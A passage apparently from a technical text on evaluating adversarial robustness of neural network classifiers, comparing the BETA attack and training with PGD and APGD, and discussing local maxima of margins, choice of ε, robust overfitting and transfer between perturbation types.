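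These results support attacking each class separately more than they support BETA itself. AutoAttack already includes a targeted attack, and 30 steps of that attack alone did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine networks and equally well on the other. An untargeted margin loss, which follows whichever rival class is currently closest, is not always better than cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues found it weaker on all five of their MNIST networks and on three of 15 CIFAR-10 networks.

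Over a broader range of defences, the choice of objective matters more. Croce and Hein ran APGD with three losses on 43 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the difference-of-logits ratio. The cross-entropy gives a weaker attack both because it is sensitive to scale and because it favours the wrong inputs, and these averages do not separate the two effects.

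Training against BETA gave mixed results. The table compares it with ordinary PGD training on an 18-layer residual network, at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and at the end of training.

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
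| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training is about as robust as PGD training and slightly more accurate on clean images. Its advantage appears at the end of training, because only PGD training has lost accuracy by then. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because APGD, normally the stronger attack, left the final PGD-trained network with higher accuracy than PGD-40 did. BETA training also needs more computation because it runs one search per wrong class. Ten steps on CIFAR-10 take 90 gradient computations per image instead of ten, and ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, would require 999 times as many as PGD training.

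Maximising margins does not remove the other two failures. The margins of a deep network can have local maxima, so an attack can end with a gap of zero for every wrong class and still miss an adversarial input. A gradient-free attack helps somewhat where gradients are useless, but its result depends on how many queries and restarts it uses. Against k-winners-take-all, whose output jumps as activations switch on and off, one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries left 20.44% accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. Only verified accuracy rules out an adversarial input that every attack has missed.

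### Inputs outside the perturbation set

Even if an attack has found the worst allowed input for every image in a dataset, the result applies only to those images, that ε and that kind of perturbation.

A small gap at one value of ε does not show that a classifier is robust at a larger value, because the gap depends only on moves inside the allowed set. In the linear example at the start, the clean margin is 0.5. If ε‖w‖₁ = 0.45, the worst allowed margin is 0.05, the gap at the worst input is zero, and the classifier is provably robust on this image. Raising ε by 12% makes the worst margin negative. The remedy is to repeat the attack at several values of ε, as Engstrom and colleagues did from zero to 16/255, and to report the whole curve.

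Gaps measured on the training images cannot reveal robust overfitting, which shows up on new images. In the PGD training run in the last table, accuracy under PGD-40 on test images fell by more than six points between the best checkpoint and the final one, while clean accuracy fell by half a point. Attacking held-out images throughout training reveals this decline, and keeping the best checkpoint limits it. Neither helps if the new images come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats that as a separate problem with its own training methods.

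Robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over only partly to others. In the experiments on film reviews, adding DeepWordBug examples to the training data raised accuracy under that attack from 20.11% to 37.43%, but raised accuracy under three word-replacement attacks by between three and six percentage points. The only direct check is to test the model against each kind of perturbation it is likely to encounter. A stationarity gap measured for one perturbation set cannot replace those tests.
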